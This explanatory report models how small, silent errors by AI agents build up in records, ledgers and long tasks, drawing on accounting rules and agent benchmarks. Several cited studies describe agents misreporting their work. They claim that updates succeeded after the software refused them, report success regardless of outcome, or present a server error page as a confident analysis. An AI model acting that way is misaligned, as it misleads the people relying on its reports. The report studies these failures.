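# Accumulated small errors by AI agents as a category of harm

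## What is an accumulated low-severity error?

An accumulated low-severity error is a small mistake that stays in a record or process, where its effect adds to those of other small mistakes. The people concerned would tolerate any one of them, such as a customer assigned to the wrong sales region or a comment in a program that no longer matches the code. The problem is an old one in bookkeeping, but it has become pressing again because companies now let AI agents edit documents, ledgers, databases and source code with little checking between edits. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it change things outside the conversation. An agent can do harm in a single action, such as deleting a database or sending a large sum to the wrong account. It can also do harm through many errors that are each too small for anyone to bother about, and it is not obvious which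 kind does more harm.

### A year of supplier records

Suppose a firm with 4,000 suppliers has an agent start maintaining its supplier file in January. The agent reads incoming emails and invoices, adds new suppliers, assigns tax codes, updates bank details and files notes from staff. It makes about 200 changes each working day, or 50,000 a year, and gets one in 500 wrong.

In February, an AI agent keeping a company's accounts puts the standard tax code on a bookseller whose books carry no sales tax. In April it merges two printing companies with nearly the same name. In June it rewrites a supplier's entry and drops the purchasing manager's note asking staff to telephone that supplier before acting on any change of bank details. Each mistake would take ten minutes to fix, but nobody fixes it because nothing goes wrong that week. By December the wrong tax code has fed into every tax calculation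 since February, and some of one printer's money has gone to the other. The missing note has caused no loss so far, and may never cause one unless a fraudster writes in with a new account number. The accountant who closes the books is working from a file with about a hundred such mistakes, and can't tell from the total where they are.

Small errors can accumulate without AI. Bacudo (2026), in *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected*, reported figures from Trustmi, a company that sells payment checks. Trustmi said that, out of $240 billion in business payments over one year, it stopped erroneous payments totaling one dollar in every 48. Duplicates made up about half of that value, data-entry slips and currency mismatches made up a fifth each, and the rest were payments to the wrong business or with a step missing. As a seller, Trustmi has an incentive to overcount, but the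 mistakes it lists are ordinary.

### The terms

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the software around the model that supplies context, calls tools, keeps state and handles retries. This distinction helps trace where a mistake came from. For example, if the harness cuts long supplier entries to fit the model's input, the model may overwrite a note it never saw.

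A record is any stored item that later work relies on, such as a supplier's entry, a clinical note or a source file. Wang and colleagues also borrow a distinction from older work on building dependable computers. A fault is a cause, an error is the wrong state that results, and a failure occurs when the system doesn't deliver what it was supposed to. At the supplier firm, the cut entry is the fault, the missing note is the error, and a payment to the fraudster would be the failure. A failure can come months after the error, and many errors never lead to one.

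The severity of an error is the harm it does on its own, and a low-severity error is one whose harm the people concerned would tolerate. Calling an error low-severity is a judgement that can turn out to be wrong, as it did with the missing note.

An error is silent if it triggers no alarm, crash or complaint when the agent makes it. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) deliberately provoked many silent errors by giving 19 current models office requests in a simulated company. In one task, the agent had to add a note to a patient's support ticket and tell the clinic that the record was up to date, but the test software refused the note and returned an explicit error message. The agent should have told the clinic that the update had failed. Models made false claims about actions or records in 290 of 2,304 runs, typically by reporting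 a change that the software had just refused. A clinic that received such a message would have had no reason to check the record. Every task contained a trap, so these results don't show how often agents make such errors in ordinary work.

The remaining terms describe how errors build up. Error inflow is the number of new errors per unit of time, about two a week at the supplier firm. Error stock is the number or share of records that are wrong at a given moment. At the firm, it reaches about a hundred by December if nobody corrects anything. The correction rate is the share of existing errors that people or software find and fix per unit of time. Dwell time is how long an error stays in a record before someone corrects it.

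Accountants debated whether to judge errors by their inflow or their accumulated stock long before AI agents existed. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006), from staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, gives the example of a company that overstates a liability by $20 a year for five years and each year judges the error too small to matter. In the fifth year, the "rollover" method counts only the $20 added that year, while the "iron curtain" method counts the full $100 on the balance sheet. SEC staff knew of companies that had relied on rollover alone until the accumulated error was so large that removing it would itself have distorted a year's income. They told companies to use both methods. The FRC, the UK audit regulator, calls the danger "aggregation risk" in *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), and defines it as the probability that undetected and uncorrected misstatements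 add up to more than the amount that would matter to a reader of the accounts. Auditors therefore plan their work around a threshold below that amount.

At least one log from a working agent system records dwell time. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a personal assistant that Wu runs himself, with silent phases lasting from 13 hours to 60 days. Wu included only incidents in which every automated indicator stayed green, and the log cannot include errors that nobody has found yet, so the range covers only silent failures that someone eventually noticed.

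### Four ways to end up with 400 wrong entries

Suppose an auditor finds 400 wrong entries in the supplier file. People would probably say that errors had accumulated, but those entries could have become wrong in quite different ways.

The agent may have overwritten the payment terms of 400 suppliers with one bad command. That is a single large failure that happened on a specific date. Somebody is likely to notice it within days, and restoring the previous day's backup repairs most of it.

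Or the agent may have misread 400 invoices on 400 separate occasions. These small errors are independent and tedious to remove, because finding one barely helps the auditor locate the others. A random sample gives a decent estimate of how many there are, but somebody still has to find each one.

A small error can also spread to other records. A wrong tax code for one supplier passes into that supplier's invoices, then the monthly tax summary, then a spreadsheet on the finance director's own laptop. Correcting the original code doesn't correct these copies. This supports Kaffes's advice in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that organisations deploying agents keep a full history of what changed, when, which agent changed it, and who relied on it next.

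A systematic error comes from a wrong rule, which produces a wrong entry every time the same case comes up. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes an example from an agent working in Odoo, a widely used package for running a business. Company policy was to order only from American vendors, and each vendor's record had a country field. The agent instead wrote a filter that accepted vendors with "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst" in their names. Odoo did not flag this, because it rejects badly formed entries but does not check entries against company policy. The models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are old by now, but the pattern does not depend on them. Every order that passes through such a filter carries the same risk, so the errors do not average out over more orders.

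Counting systematic errors is partly a matter of choice. If one bad filter produces 400 wrong orders, the count could be 400 small errors, one for each order that has to be fixed, or a single error in the filter. Anyone comparing the damage from small and large errors should record both numbers, because the choice of count can reverse the answer.

### The agent and the careless clerk

A careless clerk can make all of these errors, but more slowly than an agent. A clerk who misunderstands a tax rule might process thirty suppliers before lunch, and a colleague may notice the mistake that afternoon. An agent with the same misunderstanding can finish the whole file by then. Kaffes describes the threat as mistakes that happen "quietly, quickly, and at scale", and warns that people may take hours or days to notice them.

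Copies of a model also share its faults. Copies of one agent are likely to misread the same invoice layout, for example, while human clerks would make more varied mistakes. One copy is therefore a poor check on another. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) formalised the general problem as algorithmic monoculture. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that adopts it and still leave people worse off overall, because its failures coincide.

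Buying the second agent from another company helps less than expected, because models from different companies share some of their errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus collected 48 programs for a single specification, from five coding agents and 23 models, and found that many failed on the same inputs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate the shared fault, because when an event surprises everyone, even forecasters who reasoned well and independently err in the same direction. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites better evidence from Goel and colleagues (2025) and Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that models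 from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

An agent's doubtful entries are also hard to spot because they look like all its others, whereas a clerk often marks doubt with a blank or a question mark in the margin. In one of Wu's incidents, a logging bug put a web server's error page where the day's news signals should have been. The model turned it into a confident industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models), which the system delivered as a routine digest. Ivanov and colleagues' agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded. Jeff Seibert, who runs the accounting software company Digits, told Accounting Today, in *Humans*, that the biggest risk was a business owner who blindly trusts an AI bookkeeper, because the output "may look correct" and still break the guidelines.

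An agent has write access, so its errors can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's misleading prose does damage only after a person copies it somewhere. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a business trip, where a model can read a hotel receipt without tools but needs them to file it. With those tools, it can file the receipt wrongly or alter things that nobody asked it to touch. *Anchor* (2026) describes a benchmark for agents in business software that tests for such unrequested changes by checking that records unrelated to the task are unchanged at the end.

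Agents also have advantages, including consistency. An agent does not get bored at the three-thousandth supplier, and if it applies a wrong rule consistently, one search can find every entry it spoiled. The vendor filter was easier to look up than a clerk's bad habits because it sat in a few lines of code that anyone could have read.

The other is easy rechecking. The supplier firm could have its agent compare all 4,000 entries with the original invoices every night, which would be too tedious for a clerk. Wu's experience suggests that such checks are more useful against repeated errors than new ones. He reviewed 15 incidents and found that his automated rules had prevented none of them in advance but could block 87% of repeats. Rechecking can also do damage. In a case from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), an agent moved a set of files correctly and validated the result, then read a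 note that falsely accused it of having approved bad work before. It confirmed that its own copies were current but still redirected the links to the outdated ones, treating this as the safe response.

### The thesis, and how it could be false

The thesis is that most of the harm AI agents do to records, and to work that relies on them, comes from many small, individually tolerable mistakes that nobody removes, rather than from rare large failures. A weaker version is that these mistakes cause a substantial share of the harm, but not necessarily most of it. Either version could be false in three ways.

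People and software may correct errors as fast as agents make them, in which case the stock stays low even if the inflow is high. Some usage data suggests this happens. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its own model to classify nearly a million agent actions. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often. However, even a reversible error remains until somebody notices and fixes it, as with the bookseller's tax code. Some errors are also caught late. In the survey in Gaetano (2026), *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, more than a quarter of executives said that internal audits had found AI errors which had already reached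 the board or people outside the company.

Errors may also cancel out. In an example from the SEC staff, a company books $110 of this year's revenue in the previous year, and then books $50 of next year's revenue in this one. This year's revenue is therefore $60 too low, instead of the $110 it would have been with the first error alone. But correcting one figure can make another worse. If the company corrects only the $60 revenue shortfall, the overstatement of what customers owe rises from $50 to $110, and if it corrects only that $50 overstatement, the revenue shortfall rises to $110. Errors also cancel only in totals. A firm that overpays one printer by $500 and underpays another by $500 has a correct total, but both payments are wrong. Systematic errors in the same direction do not cancel even in the total.

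Finally, rare large errors may cause most of the damage, and the best current experiment counts against the thesis on this point. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models by having them edit documents and then undo the edits, for instance by splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and merging them again. After ten such round trips, the three strongest models had corrupted a quarter of the content on average. Models got through some rounds almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points out of 100, or more, in a single round. Drops of at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss, and no model had a lower share. The models have since been superseded, and the scores measure how far a document departs from its original, not how much the departure would harm its owner. A ledger that has lost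 a tenth of its entries will probably fail to balance at the next month-end, leading someone to look for the error, while a single wrong tax code passes that check every month.

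## How do small errors add up in a set of records?

A wrong tax code that passes every month-end check stays in the file while the agent makes new mistakes in other entries. The number of wrong entries depends on how fast the agent adds them and how fast somebody removes them. A short equation, which this report calls the stock model, combines these two rates.

### The stock model

Suppose an agent edits each record u times a month, and each edit has a chance e of turning a right record into a wrong one. People and software between them find and fix a share d of the wrong records each month. If x is the share of records that are wrong, then

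dx/dt = ue(1 − x) − d·x

The left side is the change in x per month. The first term on the right is the inflow of newly wrong records, with the factor 1 − x because a record that is already wrong can't become wrong again. The last term is the corrections. The share stops changing once the two terms are equal, which happens at

x = ue / (ue + d)

If an agent edits each of 100,000 customer records twice a month and makes a mistake in one edit out of 200 (e = 0.5%), it makes 1,000 bad edits a month. If staff fix 2% of the wrong records each month, about 10% of the records are wrong after a year, and a third are wrong in the long run. If staff fix 20% a month, the long-run share is about 4.8%.

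The long-run share depends only on the ratio of ue to d, so the correction rate matters as much as the agent's accuracy. Making the agent ten times as accurate gives the same 4.8% as making the correction rate ten times as high. If a firm buys an agent with half the error rate but has it make twice as many edits, the long-run share stays the same. Better accuracy and more frequent correction work at different speeds, though, and which is faster depends on the state of the file at the start.

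| Errors per 1,000 edits | Wrong records fixed per month | Wrong after a year, starting clean | Wrong after a year, starting one-third wrong | Wrong in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 4.4% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.1% | 27% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.5% | 3.4% | 0.5% |

A more accurate agent keeps a new file clean for a long time, but it does little for an old file that is already full of errors. A firm with such a file benefits much more from checking its existing records than from a more accurate agent.

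The number of corrections is a poor guide to how many records are wrong. In the long run, staff who fix 2% of the wrong records each month make 667 corrections a month, and staff who fix 20% make 952. The first file still has seven times as many wrong records, because its errors last 50 months on average, compared with five months in the second.

Dwell time also affects how small errors compare with a large failure. Suppose that once a year a bad command spoils 5% of the file, and a backup restores it a week later. Averaged over the year, that is 0.1% of the file, against 4.8% from the small errors. But if nobody notices the bad command, and staff find its victims at the ordinary 20% a month, it adds about two percentage points. So a large error that is also silent can do damage on the same scale as the small ones. (All this counts a month of wrongness as equally harmful in every record,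 which it usually isn't.)

### Edits that repair and checks that do damage

In the model, an edit never repairs an old error. If each edit in the 2% case also had a 10% chance of repairing a record that was already wrong, the long-run share would fall from a third to about 4%. Whether a 10% repair chance is realistic depends on the edit. An agent that changes a customer's phone number has no need to check the tax code, but one that rebuilds the whole entry from the original contract might fix errors outside its task.

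Some experiments measure repair and damage separately by having models revise their answers to test questions. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gave small open models 500 arithmetic problems, first alone and then with another model's worked solutions. Llama 3.2 got 419 right alone. Given solutions from Mistral, a weaker model on this test, it fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers and changed 114 right answers to wrong ones. Given Llama's solutions, Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones. Models often repair errors when they rework the whole problem, so the assumption is too pessimistic for edits of that kind.

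The damage rate also depends on the model's input. In a programming test, Reitich had a model revise 357 working programs, and it broke 28 of them. When he added material written by another model to the input, it broke 100. In an agent, the harness determines the model's input, so changing the harness can change e even if the model stays the same.

The model also leaves out any new errors that corrections create. If a check sometimes damages right records, it has to repair a large enough share of the wrong ones to make up for it, and that share rises as the file gets cleaner. Reitich calculates that, to break even, the repair rate has to be three times the damage rate when 75% of items are right, and 19 times when 95% are right. In the file with 4.8% wrong, an automatic reviewer that damages 1% of the right records must fix 20% of the wrong ones to keep the total number of errors from rising.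 *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly.

Recent models still make new errors when they review their own work. *SIRIS* (2026) had models decide whether to keep recommendations from a flawed simulator, and then review those decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, so its review reduced the total by only two.

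If a model reviews the same items repeatedly, the stock model still applies, with the damage rate in place of ue and the repair rate in place of d. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this version and tested it on eight models that are now old. They measured the two rates in a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions fitted well, and accuracy approached the same level regardless of where it started. This is decent evidence that the equation can describe language models, but the conditions were favorable because the model saw the original question again in every round, whereas an agent that edits a ledger may see only the result of earlier edits.

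Another simplification is that all records have the same rates. When Reitich changed the mix of easy and hard problems, predictions were off by 7 percentage points on average with one overall pair of rates, and by just under 4 with separate rates for each level of difficulty. A value of e measured on address changes may not hold for tax codes.

Data quality researchers studied the same flows before language models existed. *Estimating and improving the quality of information in a MIS* (management information system) models files such as military personnel records, where each update passes through automatic screens before it changes the record. The screens miss some bad updates and reject some correct ones. When they reject a correct update, the record stays out of date until a person reviews the case. A stricter screen therefore prevents some errors but causes others by delaying correct updates,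 an effect the simple equation leaves out.

### Reports that draw on many records

People seldom read records one at a time. A report that draws on k records, each with probability x of being wrong, has a 1 − (1 − x)^k chance of including at least one wrong record. For 10 records, that chance is about 39% if x is 4.8%, and 98% if a third of the records are wrong. At 4.8%, a report on 100 records will almost certainly contain an error, though one wrong record in 100 may not change anything the reader cares about. *Modeling Data and Process Quality in Multi-Input, Multi-Output Information Systems* gives a more general method that also estimates how large the errors in the final outputs could be.

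The formula assumes that errors are independent. If they come in clumps, fewer reports contain an error, but those that do contain more of them. In the extreme case, where errors fill whole blocks of ten records and each report draws on one block, only 4.8% of reports contain any error, and all ten records behind each of those reports are wrong. Errors from a bad rule tend to clump like this, for example in all the orders that went through one vendor filter.

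Reports also feed into other reports. *Is This Correct?* (Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2022) models how errors spread through collections such as scientific papers and code libraries. Each new item builds on one earlier item, and is more likely to build on one that already has many successors. Every new item has some chance of introducing an error, which everything built on it inherits. Adding an item sometimes triggers a check, which goes back a fixed number of steps and discards whatever it finds to rest on an error. The paper proves that errors die out if the checks are frequent enough and go back far enough. If checks are too rare or too shallow, an error can keep spreading to new items forever.

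In an office, it is easy to overlook how far back a check must go. If a supplier's entry has the wrong tax code, a clerk who compares the monthly tax summary with the invoices will find that they agree, because the error is one step further back. Comparing them every day instead of every month would not help. Real reports draw on many sources, while the model allows only one, so the model's exact thresholds don't apply to them.

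### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Errors in individual entries can partly cancel when the entries are totaled. If 10,000 entries are each off by about $10, independently and as often too high as too low, the total will typically be off by about $1,000 ($10 × √10,000). The variances of independent errors add, so the typical error grows with the square root of the number of entries. If every entry is instead $1 too high, nothing cancels, so the error grows in proportion to the number of entries and the total is off by $10,000. With only 100 entries, both kinds of error would come to about $100.

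The errors cancel out only if they are almost completely independent. If the $10 errors still average zero but each pair has a correlation of 0.01, the typical error in the total of 10,000 entries is again about $10,000.

Errors in warehouse stock records can partly cancel out or build up in one direction. In *Inspection and Replenishment Policies for Systems with Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, Kök and Shang (2007) treat the gap between recorded and actual stock as the sum of independent random errors since the last count, with an average of zero. On that assumption, the typical gap after 16 weeks without a count is only four times the gap after one week. They note that stock losses don't fit this assumption, because missing goods always push the error in the same direction. The gap from such losses grows in proportion to time.

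Copies of one model share its faults, so their errors are more likely to go in the same direction. If every copy records an invoice's total including tax as the net amount, for example, every entry is too high. Different models share errors too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the correlations between models were far above the 0.1 to 0.3 typical between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models were also more likely to agree when they were wrong, so the problem may persist as models improve.

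Having several models vote doesn't solve the problem either, at least on the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. None of these studies measured sums of money, where a shared misreading could push some amounts up and others down, in which case part of the error would still cancel.

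### Payments sent and originals overwritten

Harm can jump when the number of wrong records passes a limit. Suppose a firm's contract with a client allows up to 5% of the records to be wrong. The file with a 2% correction rate breaks that limit in the sixth month. The file with a 20% rate stays within it, but would break it if the agent made six errors per 1,000 edits instead of five. A limit like this can also hide serious errors in files that stay below it. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the SEC told companies that a misstatement isn't immaterial just because it falls below a numerical threshold.

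Fixing a record does not recover money already paid out. If the firm makes one payment a month from each record, and 4.8% of the records in the file stay wrong, it makes about 57,000 payments a year from wrong records. Many of those payments will still be correct, because the error is in a field that doesn't affect them. But the total harm keeps growing even while the number of errors in the file stays level. An average error affects five payments before somebody fixes it, or fifty at the 2% correction rate.

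Correction also needs something to compare the record with. *QFix* (2016) describes a way to trace wrong values in a database back through the log of changes to the command that caused them. The method needs an earlier state of the database that is assumed to be correct, and it can't diagnose errors from before that point. If an agent overwrites the only copy of the original, the record may be impossible to fix. Suppose one error in ten can't be fixed for this reason. After five years those errors alone would affect about 6% of the file, more than the 4.8% at which the total was supposed to settle, and the share would still be rising.

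Automatic repair can make matters worse by hiding errors. In *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing* (2026), software processed 10,158 household records that broke consistency rules and made all but 12 comply in about 23 minutes. This is useful, but compliance shows only that the rules allow a record's combination of values. If a record describes a married six-year-old, changing either the age or the marital status will satisfy the rule. If the software changes the wrong one, the record is still wrong, but checking it against the rules will no longer reveal the error.

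### When errors slow down their own correction

The correction rate has been constant so far, but it may change as errors pile up. At first it may rise, because an auditor who finds several mistakes will look harder for others. Later it may fall, because staff busy handling complaints stop doing routine checks, and because it becomes harder to tell which of two conflicting entries is right.

Suppose the correction rate is 20% a month in a clean file and drops by one percentage point for every percentage point of records that are wrong. The example file then settles at 7.3% wrong instead of 4.8%. If a bad batch of edits pushes the share of wrong records past 13.7%, corrections can no longer keep pace with new errors, and the share rises until nearly every record is wrong. Raising the agent's error rate from five to six per 1,000 edits has the same result without a bad batch, though it takes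 years. The rule is invented, so the exact figures mean little, but it shows how a file could look stable for a long time and then get much worse after a minor change.

Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, found this kind of tipping point in a simulation of people coping with a stream of interruptions, based on accidents such as the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife. In their model, unresolved interruptions pile up, and the pressure makes people work faster at first and then worse. The simulated organisation recovered when interruptions doubled for one minute, but collapsed when they rose by 120% for one minute, even though the flow then went back to normal. *Why Good Projects Go Bad* (Taylor, Ford and Johnson, 2005) extends earlier work on a similar trap to single development projects, where rework can overwhelm progress.

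The comparison with records is weak in one respect, because Rudolph and Repenning assume that people discover their mistakes immediately. In their account, pressure comes from problems that people know about, so undetected errors add none. A backlog could slow correction only after the errors were found, for example when an audit uncovered thousands of them at once.

A large stock of errors can also discourage correction even if it doesn't overload anyone. According to the SEC staff, some companies let an improper amount build up on the balance sheet until removing it would distort a year's income, and then concluded that it should stay there forever.

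### Which numbers anyone has measured

The numbers in the worked example are illustrations, not estimates of any real company's file. The edit rate u is the easiest to replace, because a firm can read it from its logs. The error chance e is harder to replace, because benchmark error rates often come from tasks chosen because they were difficult or contained a trap, and ordinary office edits may have much lower error rates. The repair and damage rates reported by Reitich and by Yang and colleagues come from test questions, and nobody seems to have measured them for agents that maintain a customer file over months.

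The correction rate d is probably the least known, since measuring it requires knowing about errors that nobody has found. Incident logs don't supply it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that incident counts are not rates unless someone also records the exposure, such as task-hours or tool calls. They also warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents that run on the same model, because such agents tend to fail together. The same caution applies to guessing d from a list of safeguards. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if they are independent, but up to 10% if they have the same blind spots.

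The error stock is much easier to measure, because someone can check a random sample. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* found that 65% of nearly 370,000 stock records at one retailer were wrong. If that share was stable, the equation implies that ue was nearly twice d. But the same 65% could come from frequent errors or from slow correction. To decide whether to pay for a more accurate agent or for more checking, a manager would also need to count new errors or measure how long errors last before they are corrected.

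## Do errors compound during a single long task?

In the standard model, every edit has the same chance of going wrong, but that chance may change during a single long task because each step builds on earlier results and the agent's input grows as it works. If mistakes make further mistakes more likely, an agent that enters 200 invoices in one run will make more than twice as many errors as one that enters 100, and splitting the work into shorter runs would be safer.

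### The textbook formula

Suppose a task has N steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the agent succeeds with probability p^N. At p = 0.99, the chance of success is 90% for 10 steps, drops below 50% at 69 steps, and is 37% for 100.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps. On the same assumptions, an agent with accuracy p per step can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. If its accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the length of task it completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. An improvement that barely shows on a short test can therefore make a big difference on a long task.

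The formula assumes the agent never corrects a mistake. If it catches and fixes 80% of its mistakes before they matter, a 1% error rate per step is effectively 0.2%, and the number of steps at which its chance of success falls to half rises from 69 to about 350.

Whether errors are independent matters just as much, because errors that cluster in a few tasks spoil fewer tasks overall. An agent that gets 5% of its steps wrong completes 36% of 20-step tasks if its errors are independent, but 95% if they all fall in the same 5% of tasks. The error rate per step is therefore not enough to calculate the success rate on long tasks.

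### Chains of twenty subtasks

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compares the independence prediction with what agents did. The researchers work at Postman, which makes tools for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. Their benchmark has 13 simulated API environments, or "worlds", in which something is always broken. In one task, a nightly download fails because a login token has expired, and the agent has to refresh the token and fetch the current reading.

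A model generated each world one subtask at a time. A weaker model had to solve each new subtask in at least three of ten attempts, and the state after a successful attempt became the starting point for the next subtask. Eleven worlds reached the full 20 subtasks. Agents attempted each subtask on its own. They also attempted chains of up to 20 subtasks, which started from the world's initial state and had one goal centered on the last subtask.

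GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks, which predicts a success rate of about 35% on chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of them. Across all 19 models, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%, excluding two worlds where no model passed some of the chains. For chains of two, the predicted and actual rates were both about 84%.

Part of this gap comes from the grading, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. The grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depends on, and the dependencies are sparse. In the worlds that remained, the median successful run on a 20-subtask chain made 14 calls, so agents were evidently not working through every subtask. GPT-5.5's 72.7% is about what a chain of six subtasks would produce if errors were independent. Wan and colleagues also suggest that a model that copes with the early part of a world tends to cope with the rest. They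 did not measure how much each explanation contributes, so the experiment is better evidence against multiplying subtask scores than evidence that agents recover well.

The failures were also spread very unevenly across worlds. In the nine remaining worlds, 219 runs on the longest chains failed. In 169 of these, the agent left the simulated system in the correct state and failed only on the final answer, for example by leaving out a field. Just two worlds accounted for 167 of those 169 runs. Long chains seem to have hurt agents mainly by giving them more chances to encounter a particular difficulty.

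### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

The hazard is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. Under p^N, it is constant. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that the hazard is also roughly constant for real agents if one measures a task's length by the time a human needs to complete it. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks.

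Ord based this on 170 tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. A constant chance of failure per minute fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. It implies that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, those lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

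Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis based on the Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k. The hazard is constant during the task if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

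Ord also pointed out that the data show little about high reliability, which matters in work such as bookkeeping. The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that a curve of this kind cannot show whether the hazard falls during a task, because it compares different tasks of different lengths, and some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 10% chance of failure at every step, and half are easy, with a 1% chance. Among one-step tasks, 5.5% fail. But lengthening tasks from 30 steps to 31 loses only 1.5% of the successes, because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. The apparent hazard falls by almost three quarters, even though the hazard within each task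 is constant.

Statisticians call this hidden difference in difficulty "frailty", and Ord had raised the possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that frailty can hide a rising hazard as well as a constant one. In his model, an estimated Weibull k of 0.6 shows only that the true k within tasks is at least 0.6.

Running the same tasks twice shows how much they differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of its attempts on tasks of a certain length. Two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time if the tasks are all equally hard, but 50% of the time if the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. Zhao uses the agreement between runs to estimate k. In METR's data, he found no evidence of a falling hazard. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, his estimates pointed to a rising one. In the newer release, that result disappeared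 when he kept only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated.

Even this method relies on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps done as a short task. Final scores usually aren't enough to test this, because success would fall with length whether early steps are harder in long tasks or the hazard rises along the way.

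### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested the prefix assumption in four experiments, with the main comparisons fixed in advance. The model received a starting number and two lists, and had to repeatedly multiply the number by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other. Every value stayed between 0 and 9. The short task had 24 steps, and the long task had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. Each experiment used 100 new problems, with eight runs at each length.

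In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model with reasoning switched on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs and 573 of 800 long ones, a drop of 15.5 percentage points on identical steps. The drop was 13 to 14 points in the second experiment and 9.5 in the third. In the fourth, gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 points worse on its first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps.

The third experiment separated possible causes by giving the model long lists but asking for only 24 values. The longer lists caused most of the drop, although they added just 144 tokens (short pieces of text) to the input. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists caused about half of the drop, and asking for more values seemed to cause much of the rest.

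The hazard also rose within runs. If it had stayed constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the actual chance was on average 50 percentage points lower than that. Earlier wrong values can't have caused the rise, because Zhao's hazard includes only the first wrong value in each run.

When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, its error rate fell back to about the level of a short task. This suggests that an office could limit the problem by, for example, reconciling the ledger after every hundred invoices and restarting the agent from the confirmed balance. Without the reconciliation, the new run would carry over any mistake from the old one.

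These results came from two fairly small models solving puzzles without tools. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) used a task closer to clerical work and tracked separate skills over hundreds of steps. The model continued to process the current item about as accurately as before and kept a running counter without mistakes, but it got worse at telling whether it had seen a record before. It missed duplicates from long ago and flagged new records as duplicates. Larger Qwen3 models had a lower risk of such errors. These errors would be expensive in accounts payable, where duplicates were the costliest mistake in Trustmi's figures. When Serval put irrelevant text before each step, the model also failed to keep the counter correctly in every repetition.

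### Errors that lead to more errors

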